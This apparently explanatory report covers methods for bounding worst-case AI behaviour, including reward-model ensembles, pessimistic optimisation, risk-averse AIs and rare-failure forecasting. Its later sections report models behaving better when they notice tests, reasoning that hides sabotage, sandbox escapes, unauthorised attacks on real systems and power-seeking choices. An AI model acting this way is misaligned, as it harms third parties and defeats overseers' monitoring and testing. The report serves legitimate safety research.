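*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer forgets about lava, and the training maps contain none. On those maps, a goal that severely penalises lava would lead to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the proxy goal the designer wrote is no evidence against a lava penalty. The robot samples several plausible goals, scores each route by its worst result under any of them, and picks the route with the highest score. Some of the sampled goals penalise lava, so the robot goes round it.

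The tests used small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

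In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and no direct sign of lava. The method still helped when the designer had fitted the proxy directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The proxy was then no longer a linear function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder to infer the possible goals and the uncertainty about them.

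The researchers tried three reference points, and the best one set the score for the robot's average behaviour in training to zero. The robot also did substantially better when it planned for the worst sampled goal at each step separately than when it planned for one worst goal over the whole route. The researchers suggest that the whole-route method needs a single sampled goal that is right about every type of terrain, which is less likely in a small sample.

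Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not prove a limit on harm. The maximin guarantee applies only if the true goal is among the samples, which requires a prior that includes it. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what the designer wants. The method can also be too cautious, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers think the robot will eventually need to ask the designer about such cases.

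### Using disagreement between reward models

For language models, a developer can train several reward models and treat each one as a plausible goal. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of such a group, or ensemble:

- the mean score
- the lowest score, which is maximin
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

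They argue that using the lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate V. This must hold for every reply the search might select, although the member can differ between replies. The lowest score then never exceeds V, so a high score guarantees a high V.

V can still fall. Suppose one reply has a V of 5 and a lowest score of 1, while another has a V of 2 and a lowest score of 2. Neither lowest score exceeds its reply's V, but selecting the reply with the higher lowest score reduces V from 5 to 2. The condition guarantees a minimum level of V, but not that V rises with the lowest score.

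This condition is also hard to meet under strong optimisation. If each of five members independently overestimated 20 per cent of bad replies, all five would overestimate one bad reply in 3,125. A search through 12,500 bad replies would find about four such replies.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for V. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

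In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean showed some when the labels were noisy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final V over single models by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and 75 per cent when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered V.

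Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They trained language models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on ordinary replies. But when two of them from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time.

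This diversity improved results on a summarisation task. A larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by an ensemble from different initial runs above the base policy's in 90 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble from the same initial run, the kind Coste and colleagues used, and 85.3 per cent for single models.

However, the whole ensemble shared some errors. About 8 per cent of the replies in the training data for a helpful assistant used one list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's replies did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

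*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains this mathematically. The 2026 paper *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that a larger ensemble approaches the right policy if its average score is unbiased, but otherwise approaches the policy that suits the biased average. To see why, write the score of member i as

Uᵢ = V + B + Xᵢ,

where B is an error that all members share and the Xᵢ are independent. Averaging k members divides the variance of the independent part by k but leaves B unchanged. The lowest score does not remove B either. If the members disagree by about the same amount on every reply, taking the lowest score reduces every score by a similar amount and hardly changes the ranking. Caution helps only when the members disagree more about the replies that they overrate.

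Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles show uncertainty well in borderline cases but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. This is a serious weakness in a defence against extremal Goodhart, because the members' agreement may be most misleading on the replies that a strong search finds.

Evidence is mixed on which rule works best. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score worked worse overall, though cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller summarisation models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) nevertheless prefers the lowest score because it is simple and, in the researchers' view, better at reducing uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge.

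### Goals that match the proxy in ordinary conditions

Instead of training several reward models, a designer can consider every goal that is close enough to the proxy under the base policy. Suppose the average squared error of the proxy there is at most ε². For any policy P, the worst such goal gives

average V ≥ average U − ε · √(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of P from the base policy. With ε = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 3 can lose at most 0.2 to error, while one with a divergence of 99 can lose 1. The penalty therefore grows as a policy favours replies that are rare under the base policy, because large errors on rare replies hardly affect ε.

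*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses this principle in a method called inference-time pessimism, which chooses among sampled replies. The guarantee compares it with any target policy. Let C be 1 plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. With the best setting, the method's average V falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

√(C · ε²).

The paper also proves that no method can do better in general, except by a constant factor. Best-of-n has a shortfall of about the cube root of C · ε², even with the ideal n. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the shortfall at C = 10 and ε = 0.01 is about 0.03 for the cautious method and 0.1 for best-of-n.

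The guarantee assumes that scores have a limited range and that the designer knows ε and C well enough to choose the setting. For any fixed setting, drawing more replies cannot push V below a certain level, although V may fall towards that level.

The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 replies per question. OASST was the smallest of the four reward models tested and ARMO the largest.

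| Questions | Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| School mathematics | ARMO | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| University-level mathematics and chemistry | OASST | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| University-level mathematics and chemistry | ARMO | +16.2 | +21.1 |
| Competition mathematics | OASST | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Competition mathematics | ARMO | +21.7 | +26.7 |

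The cautious method helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on school mathematics. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant, even though the researchers used the method's best setting. They point out that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n has nearly the same guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy and goal be correlated in the situations that the base policy visits. In their traffic simulation, the base policy imitates human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But an optimised policy made self-driving cars block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

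As described earlier, the chi-squared penalty on departures from the situations the base policy encounters comes with a lower limit on the gain in V. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, but if designers can raise this limit above zero, they know that V has risen. The penalised policy did better than the base policy in all five tests, but it was far from ideal in the pandemic simulation, where it scored −11.17, compared with −2.65 for a policy trained on the true reward.

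The exact worst case is slightly better than this limit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to every goal that has correlation r with the proxy. If we measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, any such goal has the form

V = r·U + √(1 − r²) · W,

where W is uncorrelated with U under the base policy. The proxy gives no information about W, so the worst case is the W that falls most. If a policy raises the average U by g, this accounts for g² of its chi-squared divergence. The rest of the divergence can lower W, so the guaranteed gain is

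r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

When r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, V must rise by at least 0.8, but the formula from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a rise of only 0.5. If g is instead 1.5 and χ² is 9, the two lower bounds are almost the same, and both allow V to fall by nearly 0.4.

Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case scores than the earlier method across the five environments, with similar true rewards. The better worst-case scores are partly expected, because their method optimises them directly. On the language-model task, an ensemble improved V only slightly and had a lower worst-case score than their method.

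Both formulas fail if the policy does anything the base policy never does, because the correlation doesn't constrain V there and the possible loss is unlimited. Some trained policies did this. Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case scores and reported how often they occurred. Training the divergence-estimating network more thoroughly made them less common.

### How large should the set of goals be?

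If the set of candidate goals is too small, it may omit the true goal, and the guarantee would no longer apply, but a set that is too large may rule out every useful option. For example, if the set includes both V and −V, and doing nothing scores zero, any option with a non-zero score is worse than doing nothing under one of them.

Liu and colleagues tested a way to narrow the set by assuming that V was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic simulation, with no negative weights. This gave the best worst-case scores when the assumption was right, but the advantage shrank when V depended on features missing from training. The version without this assumption was much less affected.

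Liu and colleagues also had to choose r without knowing the true correlation. They tried several values for each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. A high r produces a small set and an encouraging guarantee, but that guarantee does not hold if the real correlation is lower. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

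### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a compromise between the average and maximin, is the average result over the worst fraction q of cases, by probability. It equals the ordinary average when q = 1 and approaches the worst case as q approaches zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work on it by Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) as one alternative to their own rule.

The table applies it to the original three goals.

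| Fraction q | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | 4 |
| 0.2 | −5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.35 |

B is better for any q below about 0.59. Suppose we now add the fourth goal with a weight of 1 per cent and reduce the other weights in proportion. B scores −1 under this goal. With q = 0.1, B's conditional value at risk is 3.5, so B is still better than doing nothing. If B scored −1,000 under the fourth goal, its conditional value at risk would be about −96, and the rule would reject it.

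Weighting the goals makes an unlikely goal matter in proportion to its weight and the size of the harm, so adding one more remote possibility does not automatically rule out every action. But the designer needs trustworthy weights. Conditional value at risk is the worst average obtainable by multiplying each goal's weight by at most 1/q. It allows for weights that are wrong by up to that factor, but a goal with zero weight is still ignored.

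### Making the AI itself risk-averse

All these methods try to protect people when the system's designers are unsure of the goal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a second line of defence for systems that have already acquired the wrong goal. Developers would train AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, and then pay them to cooperate. For a system with resources worth w dollars, the ideal utility is

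u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means more aversion to risk. Utility can never exceed 1, however much the system gains.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the system thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success. Success would bring it vast resources, with a utility of almost 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects people to pay a promised x dollars with a probability of only 51 per cent. It will cooperate if

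0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50.

This requires x to exceed 100 · log 51, so an offer of $394 is enough. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million. For a system that valued every dollar equally, the offer would have to be about 98 per cent of what a successful rebellion would bring it.

No offer would work on a system that thought rebellion was more likely to succeed than people were to pay, so the proposal does not limit the worst case from a system that is nearly certain it could take over. Forethought hopes to make deals with less powerful systems first, and to pay them to reveal their real goals or do safety research. In the newsletter discussion, a reader objected that there would be no failed rebellions to serve as a warning. Forethought replied that a system that revealed its misalignment for payment would provide similar evidence without the damage.

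More risk aversion is not always better. With α = 0.1, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than take a 51 per cent chance of $394. Maximin would not help either, because both rebellion and cooperation could leave the system with nothing. Their worst outcomes are therefore the same, and the rule gives no reason to prefer cooperation.

It is practical to train systems only on small gambles, but the caution they learn must hold when the stakes are enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests this with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option in 2.45 per cent of choices with astronomically high stakes. After training on low stakes, it did so in 46 to 67 per cent, depending on the method. The effect carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but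 even with the best method, the model chose something other than "Cooperate" about a third of the time.

Training for risk aversion can also change other behaviour. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that this training made models more likely to prefer short-term rewards, and advises developers not to rely on it for safety until they understand such side effects.

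## How can worst-case behaviour be measured before it occurs?

Several of the guarantees described so far depend on how often the base policy does serious harm, which designers rarely know. Ordinary testing gives only a loose bound on this rate.

### Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of uses. If testers run n independent tests on typical inputs, they will see no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

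p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. The true failure rate may be far below what such tests can detect, or even zero, but a test with no failures can't show this. Random tests cannot distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both almost always produce zero failures (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

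Optimisation can make harmful replies that testing missed much more frequent. If 10,000 tests of a base policy find no harmful replies, such replies could still make up 3 in 10,000 of its output. If the proxy ranks those replies highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would produce a harmful reply 3 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 sampling would do so about 26 per cent of the time.

The limit also holds only if testers recognise every failure. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its measured rates of cheating by AI models as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only 60 per cent of failures, the limit after 10,000 tests with no detected failures is 5 in 10,000.

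### Searching for failures

Testers can look for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with agents that drove simulated cars or controlled a simulated humanoid body. Their method concentrates tests on situations likely to cause a failure, but still estimates how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

The standard way to make such an estimate is importance sampling. Let D(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and S(x) the probability that the search chooses it. F(x) is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not. Then

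failure rate = average of F(x) · D(x)/S(x) over the tests.

Suppose one drive in a million includes an icy bend, and a car crashes on half of those bends. The crash rate is one in two million, so 10,000 ordinary drives would almost certainly include no crash. If the search puts an icy bend in half of its 10,000 tests, about 2,500 will end in a crash. Each crash is given a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, which is the frequency of icy bends in ordinary drives divided by their frequency in the tests. Dividing the total weight by 10,000 tests gives 0.0000005, the correct crash rate.

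Uesato and colleagues found catastrophic failures and estimated their frequency several orders of magnitude faster than random testing could, in minutes or hours rather than days.

The estimate is less reliable if the search tries a dangerous situation too rarely. Suppose the car also crashes whenever it meets a certain kind of roadworks, which occurs in one drive in 100,000, but the search tries it only once in ten million tests. The true crash rate is then 21 times the rate on icy bends alone. In 999 out of 1,000 programmes of 10,000 tests, the roadworks never come up, so the estimate is far too low. In the remaining programme, a single crash has a weight of 100 and makes the estimate about 1,000 times too high, which is why the method is still correct on average.

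A search can prove that a failure exists, but finding none does not prove that none remains. Jones and colleagues describe two opposite errors. An optimiser may find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, or it may miss a common one because it searches the wrong inputs or stops too early.

A search for rare failures also has few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues addressed this by learning from the failures of related, less robust agents. Their approach works if a strong agent fails in the same ways as a weak one, which is doubtful for extremal Goodhart. Yudkowsky's smile-maximising system, for example, makes tiny faces only once it is highly capable, so records of weaker versions would not include that failure.

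### Extrapolating from the observed tail

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe reply could still produce a harmful one on another attempt. They call the probability of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability. An elicitation probability of one in ten is a much stronger warning than one in a billion, even if both queries produced safe replies in the test.

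Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n future queries from a smaller test of m queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
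4. Find the score that one query in n should exceed, which is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back to a probability.

Steps 4 and 5 together give

−log p(n) = c · n^(−k),

where k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a). As n grows, −log p falls towards zero, so p rises towards 1.

The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. If the largest of many independent draws from one distribution, after rescaling, has a distribution that approaches a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is a good approximation far enough into the tail.

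Suppose the top one in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by two-thirds.

| Number of queries (n) | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 queries, with one reply to each, would probably show no failures here. But the forecast is that a million queries would include at least one that is fairly likely to produce the behaviour.

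To test the method, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They made forecasts for four Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For most tests, they chose a particular harmful sentence or keyword as the behaviour, because the model's output probabilities then give the elicitation probability without repeated sampling.

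They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They then used multiple-choice questions to test whether each set led the model to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

The table gives the typical factor by which forecasts were wrong, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

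| Forecast | Tail method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one harmful reply | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions above a threshold | 11 | 13,000 |

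The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent.

For harmful information, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must typically have been off by a factor of more than 3,000. The tail method underestimated the true value in 34 per cent of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72 per cent. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

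A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled many complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In some cases, no test query produced such instructions more than half the time, but a later query did. The method predicted this in 75 per cent of those cases.

The forecasts can also help a tester with a fixed budget choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts identified the option that found the riskier query 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

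### What happens if the tail changes

Tail extrapolation assumes that the riskiest future queries continue the pattern of the riskiest test queries. A change of regime breaks that pattern.

In the example above, the fitted line implies that about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour at least half the time. If one query in 100,000 contained an unusual combination of features that always triggers the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries would still have a 99 per cent chance of including no such query. The data and the fitted line would then look the same as before, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 24,000.

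Extreme value theory does not rule this out, because it describes what happens as the number of draws grows without limit, and does not guarantee that 1,000 queries, or a million, are enough for the final pattern to appear. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they never forecast beyond three orders of magnitude.

The test queries and future queries also came from the same source in every experiment. The results are good evidence that tails often keep their shape when people ask more of the same kind of question. They are much weaker evidence about a system under strong optimisation, which favours unusual states, or about attackers who change their queries after seeing what works. Jones and colleagues leave such shifts to future research.

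More recent work focuses on measuring small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes two examples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies to a given query more common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would produce them. This needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. Dorman and colleagues take a random walk through complete replies, weighted towards the rare behaviour. These methods could reduce the computation needed for step 1 of the forecast, but they do not show whether the line in step 3 continues.

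### Estimating probabilities from inside the model

A search has to find an input that causes the failure, which may be practically impossible. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, give the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but someone who understands the function can estimate the probability of that code at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

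They wanted to know whether they could make similar estimates from a language model's internal activity. In their experiments, the rare event was the model giving one particular token the highest probability of coming next. The inputs came from eight precisely defined distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers.

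For each model and distribution, the researchers ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would usually not have produced the chosen token even once.

| Method | How it makes an estimate |
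|---|---|
| Independent-token search | Favours each input token according to its average effect on the target's score, then applies importance sampling |
| Random-walk search | Changes one input token at a time to find combinations that favour the target, then applies importance sampling |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs |
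| Gaussian Logit Difference | Fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score |

Both search methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference barely beat giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. The independent-token search did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

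Quadratic Logit Decomposition can estimate very small probabilities because it pairs each example of one part with every example of the other. With 65,536 examples of each part, this gives about 4.3 billion pairs, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. But two parts can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in extreme cases. If the target appears only when both parts take an unusual form together, and they do so more often than they would if they were independent, the estimate will be too low.

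The ranking of the methods also depends on how researchers score them. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/e − log(p/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's results were adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not have those probabilities, since the methods are meant to estimate them.

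Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions, with a loss that stays finite at zero. They also added a method that works on internal states instead of text:

1. Start with many internal states typical of ordinary inputs, and measure how far each is from producing the target token.
2. Keep the closest ones and record what fraction they make up.
3. Copy these states and change them slightly at random, rejecting any change that moves a state back past the cutoff.
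4. Repeat until the remaining states produce the target, then multiply all the fractions together.

Nine rounds that each keep one state in ten would give an estimate of one in a billion, although no single round involves an event rarer than one in ten.

This method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The search methods often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and estimated zero. For a catastrophic failure, a developer might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

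The new method uses a fitted distribution to determine which internal states are typical. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to cases where the tail of this distribution did not match the model's real states. Looking inside a model therefore still requires an assumption about the tail.

In related research that Parulekar and Liu describe, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how statistical summaries of the input change as they pass through a network, without drawing any samples. This can estimate the probability of some rare events better than sampling does. However, their networks have random weights and normally distributed inputs, and training may create the sort of organised dependence that these calculations leave out.

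All these experiments are a long way from measuring a catastrophic action by an AI agent. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that developers could simply block a single bad token, whereas the behaviour of concern probably involves long passages of text or many actions.

### Models that notice tests

A measured failure rate is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Language models increasingly have the information and ability to tell a test from real use. In tests for sabotage, AISI found that every model it examined could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. This result does not show how often models make the distinction unprompted or act on it.

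Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tries to measure how far awareness of being tested shapes a model's decisions. Its investigators examine the model's internal activity during a simulated audit, and a judge then scores the effect on a decision. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the threshold for such an effect, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In the post, cheema argues that Anthropic reports little about the direction or size of the effect, so readers cannot tell how much to adjust the other audit results.

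A small experiment gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting, forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when an extra line stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

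Suppose a model misbehaves 34 per cent of the time in real use but only 7 per cent of the time when it notices a test. If it notices nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of about 10 per cent. The real gap could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some attempts even without the extra line.

The effect can be far worse for rare failures. Suppose a model recognises all but one in 1,000 tests and never misbehaves when it recognises one. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about ten of them provide any information about its behaviour in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate there, at 95 per cent confidence, is then about 26 per cent, instead of the 3 in 10,000 that would apply if every test were informative. Running more tests of the same kind would lower this limit very slowly, or not at all if the model recognised every test.

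Tail extrapolation has the same weakness. If a model recognises all the test queries, their elicitation probabilities describe how it behaves under test, and the fitted line extrapolates that behaviour to larger numbers of queries. If the model then notices that it is not being tested, the effect is like a change of regime, and the fitted line may no longer apply.

Detecting failures may also become harder. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties needed for this monitoring are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, in AISI's sabotage tests, when Claude Mythos Preview continued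 an act of sabotage that had already begun, its reasoning did not match its actions in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two earlier models.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model says it believes the setting is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested.

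### What published failure rates show about rare events

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports one of the most detailed sets of published rates of sandbox escape. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Siren, a test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani developed at Anthropic, gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful just outside it.

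Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newest Claude models reached outside their sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes these figures to Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, and gives misuse rates of 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

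Siren is a directed search in which people, rather than a program, choose the dangerous situations. Its results show that the behaviour exists and that newer models misbehave less under these conditions. They do not measure how often it happens in ordinary work, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world probabilities. Importance sampling could convert them into real-world rates, but only if someone knew how often each kind of scenario occurs in practice. If one real task in 10,000 were as tempting as a Siren scenario, a misuse rate of 1 per cent would produce one such failure in a million tasks, not counting failures of other kinds.

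With several protective measures combined, including clearer instructions and a check on each action, the misuse rate fell to zero for five of the six models. If each model tried each of the roughly 1,700 scenarios once, the zero-failure limit is about one in 570, even for scenarios of exactly this type. The scenarios share only 26 sandbox designs, so they are not fully independent. If a model's behaviour depended mainly on the design, the limit from 26 designs without misuse would be about 11 per cent of designs.

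The reason for an improvement also matters, because better training would probably carry over to real use, at least in similar situations, whereas noticing the test would not. Anthropic thinks that training on boundaries may have helped in Siren, but has not fully identified the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better on the AISI security test because of their training or because they noticed the test.

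Rates also depend heavily on which cases investigators count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs in the AISI test. Those runs had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. With so few runs, the underlying rate in the same conditions could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 per cent.

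Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

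Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the model had little or no opportunity to cause this kind of incident in most of the extra transcripts. Neither rate would predict how often a more capable model with regular internet access would fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations, including that models may notice tests more often than the company believes and that their behaviour may change suddenly with scale.

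### Testing closer to real use

To deal with models that behave well only in tests, Wu and Hilton suggest that developers define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give a nonzero probability to anything the model might encounter in use. Developers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action across the whole distribution, without having to find an input that triggers one. The estimate would have to be accurate even for probabilities too small to check with random tests. The definition of a catastrophic action would also have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

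Measuring behaviour during real use avoids some of these difficulties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but control should depend more on gradual release and continuous monitoring. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries and forecasting how much longer a system can operate at low risk. Developers could update the forecast as conditions changed. But the forecast gives a warning only if the risk rises gradually enough for them to react. If the risk jumps at some boundary, the first query beyond it could cause the failure they hoped to prevent.

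## Can training or proof guarantee an acceptable worst case?

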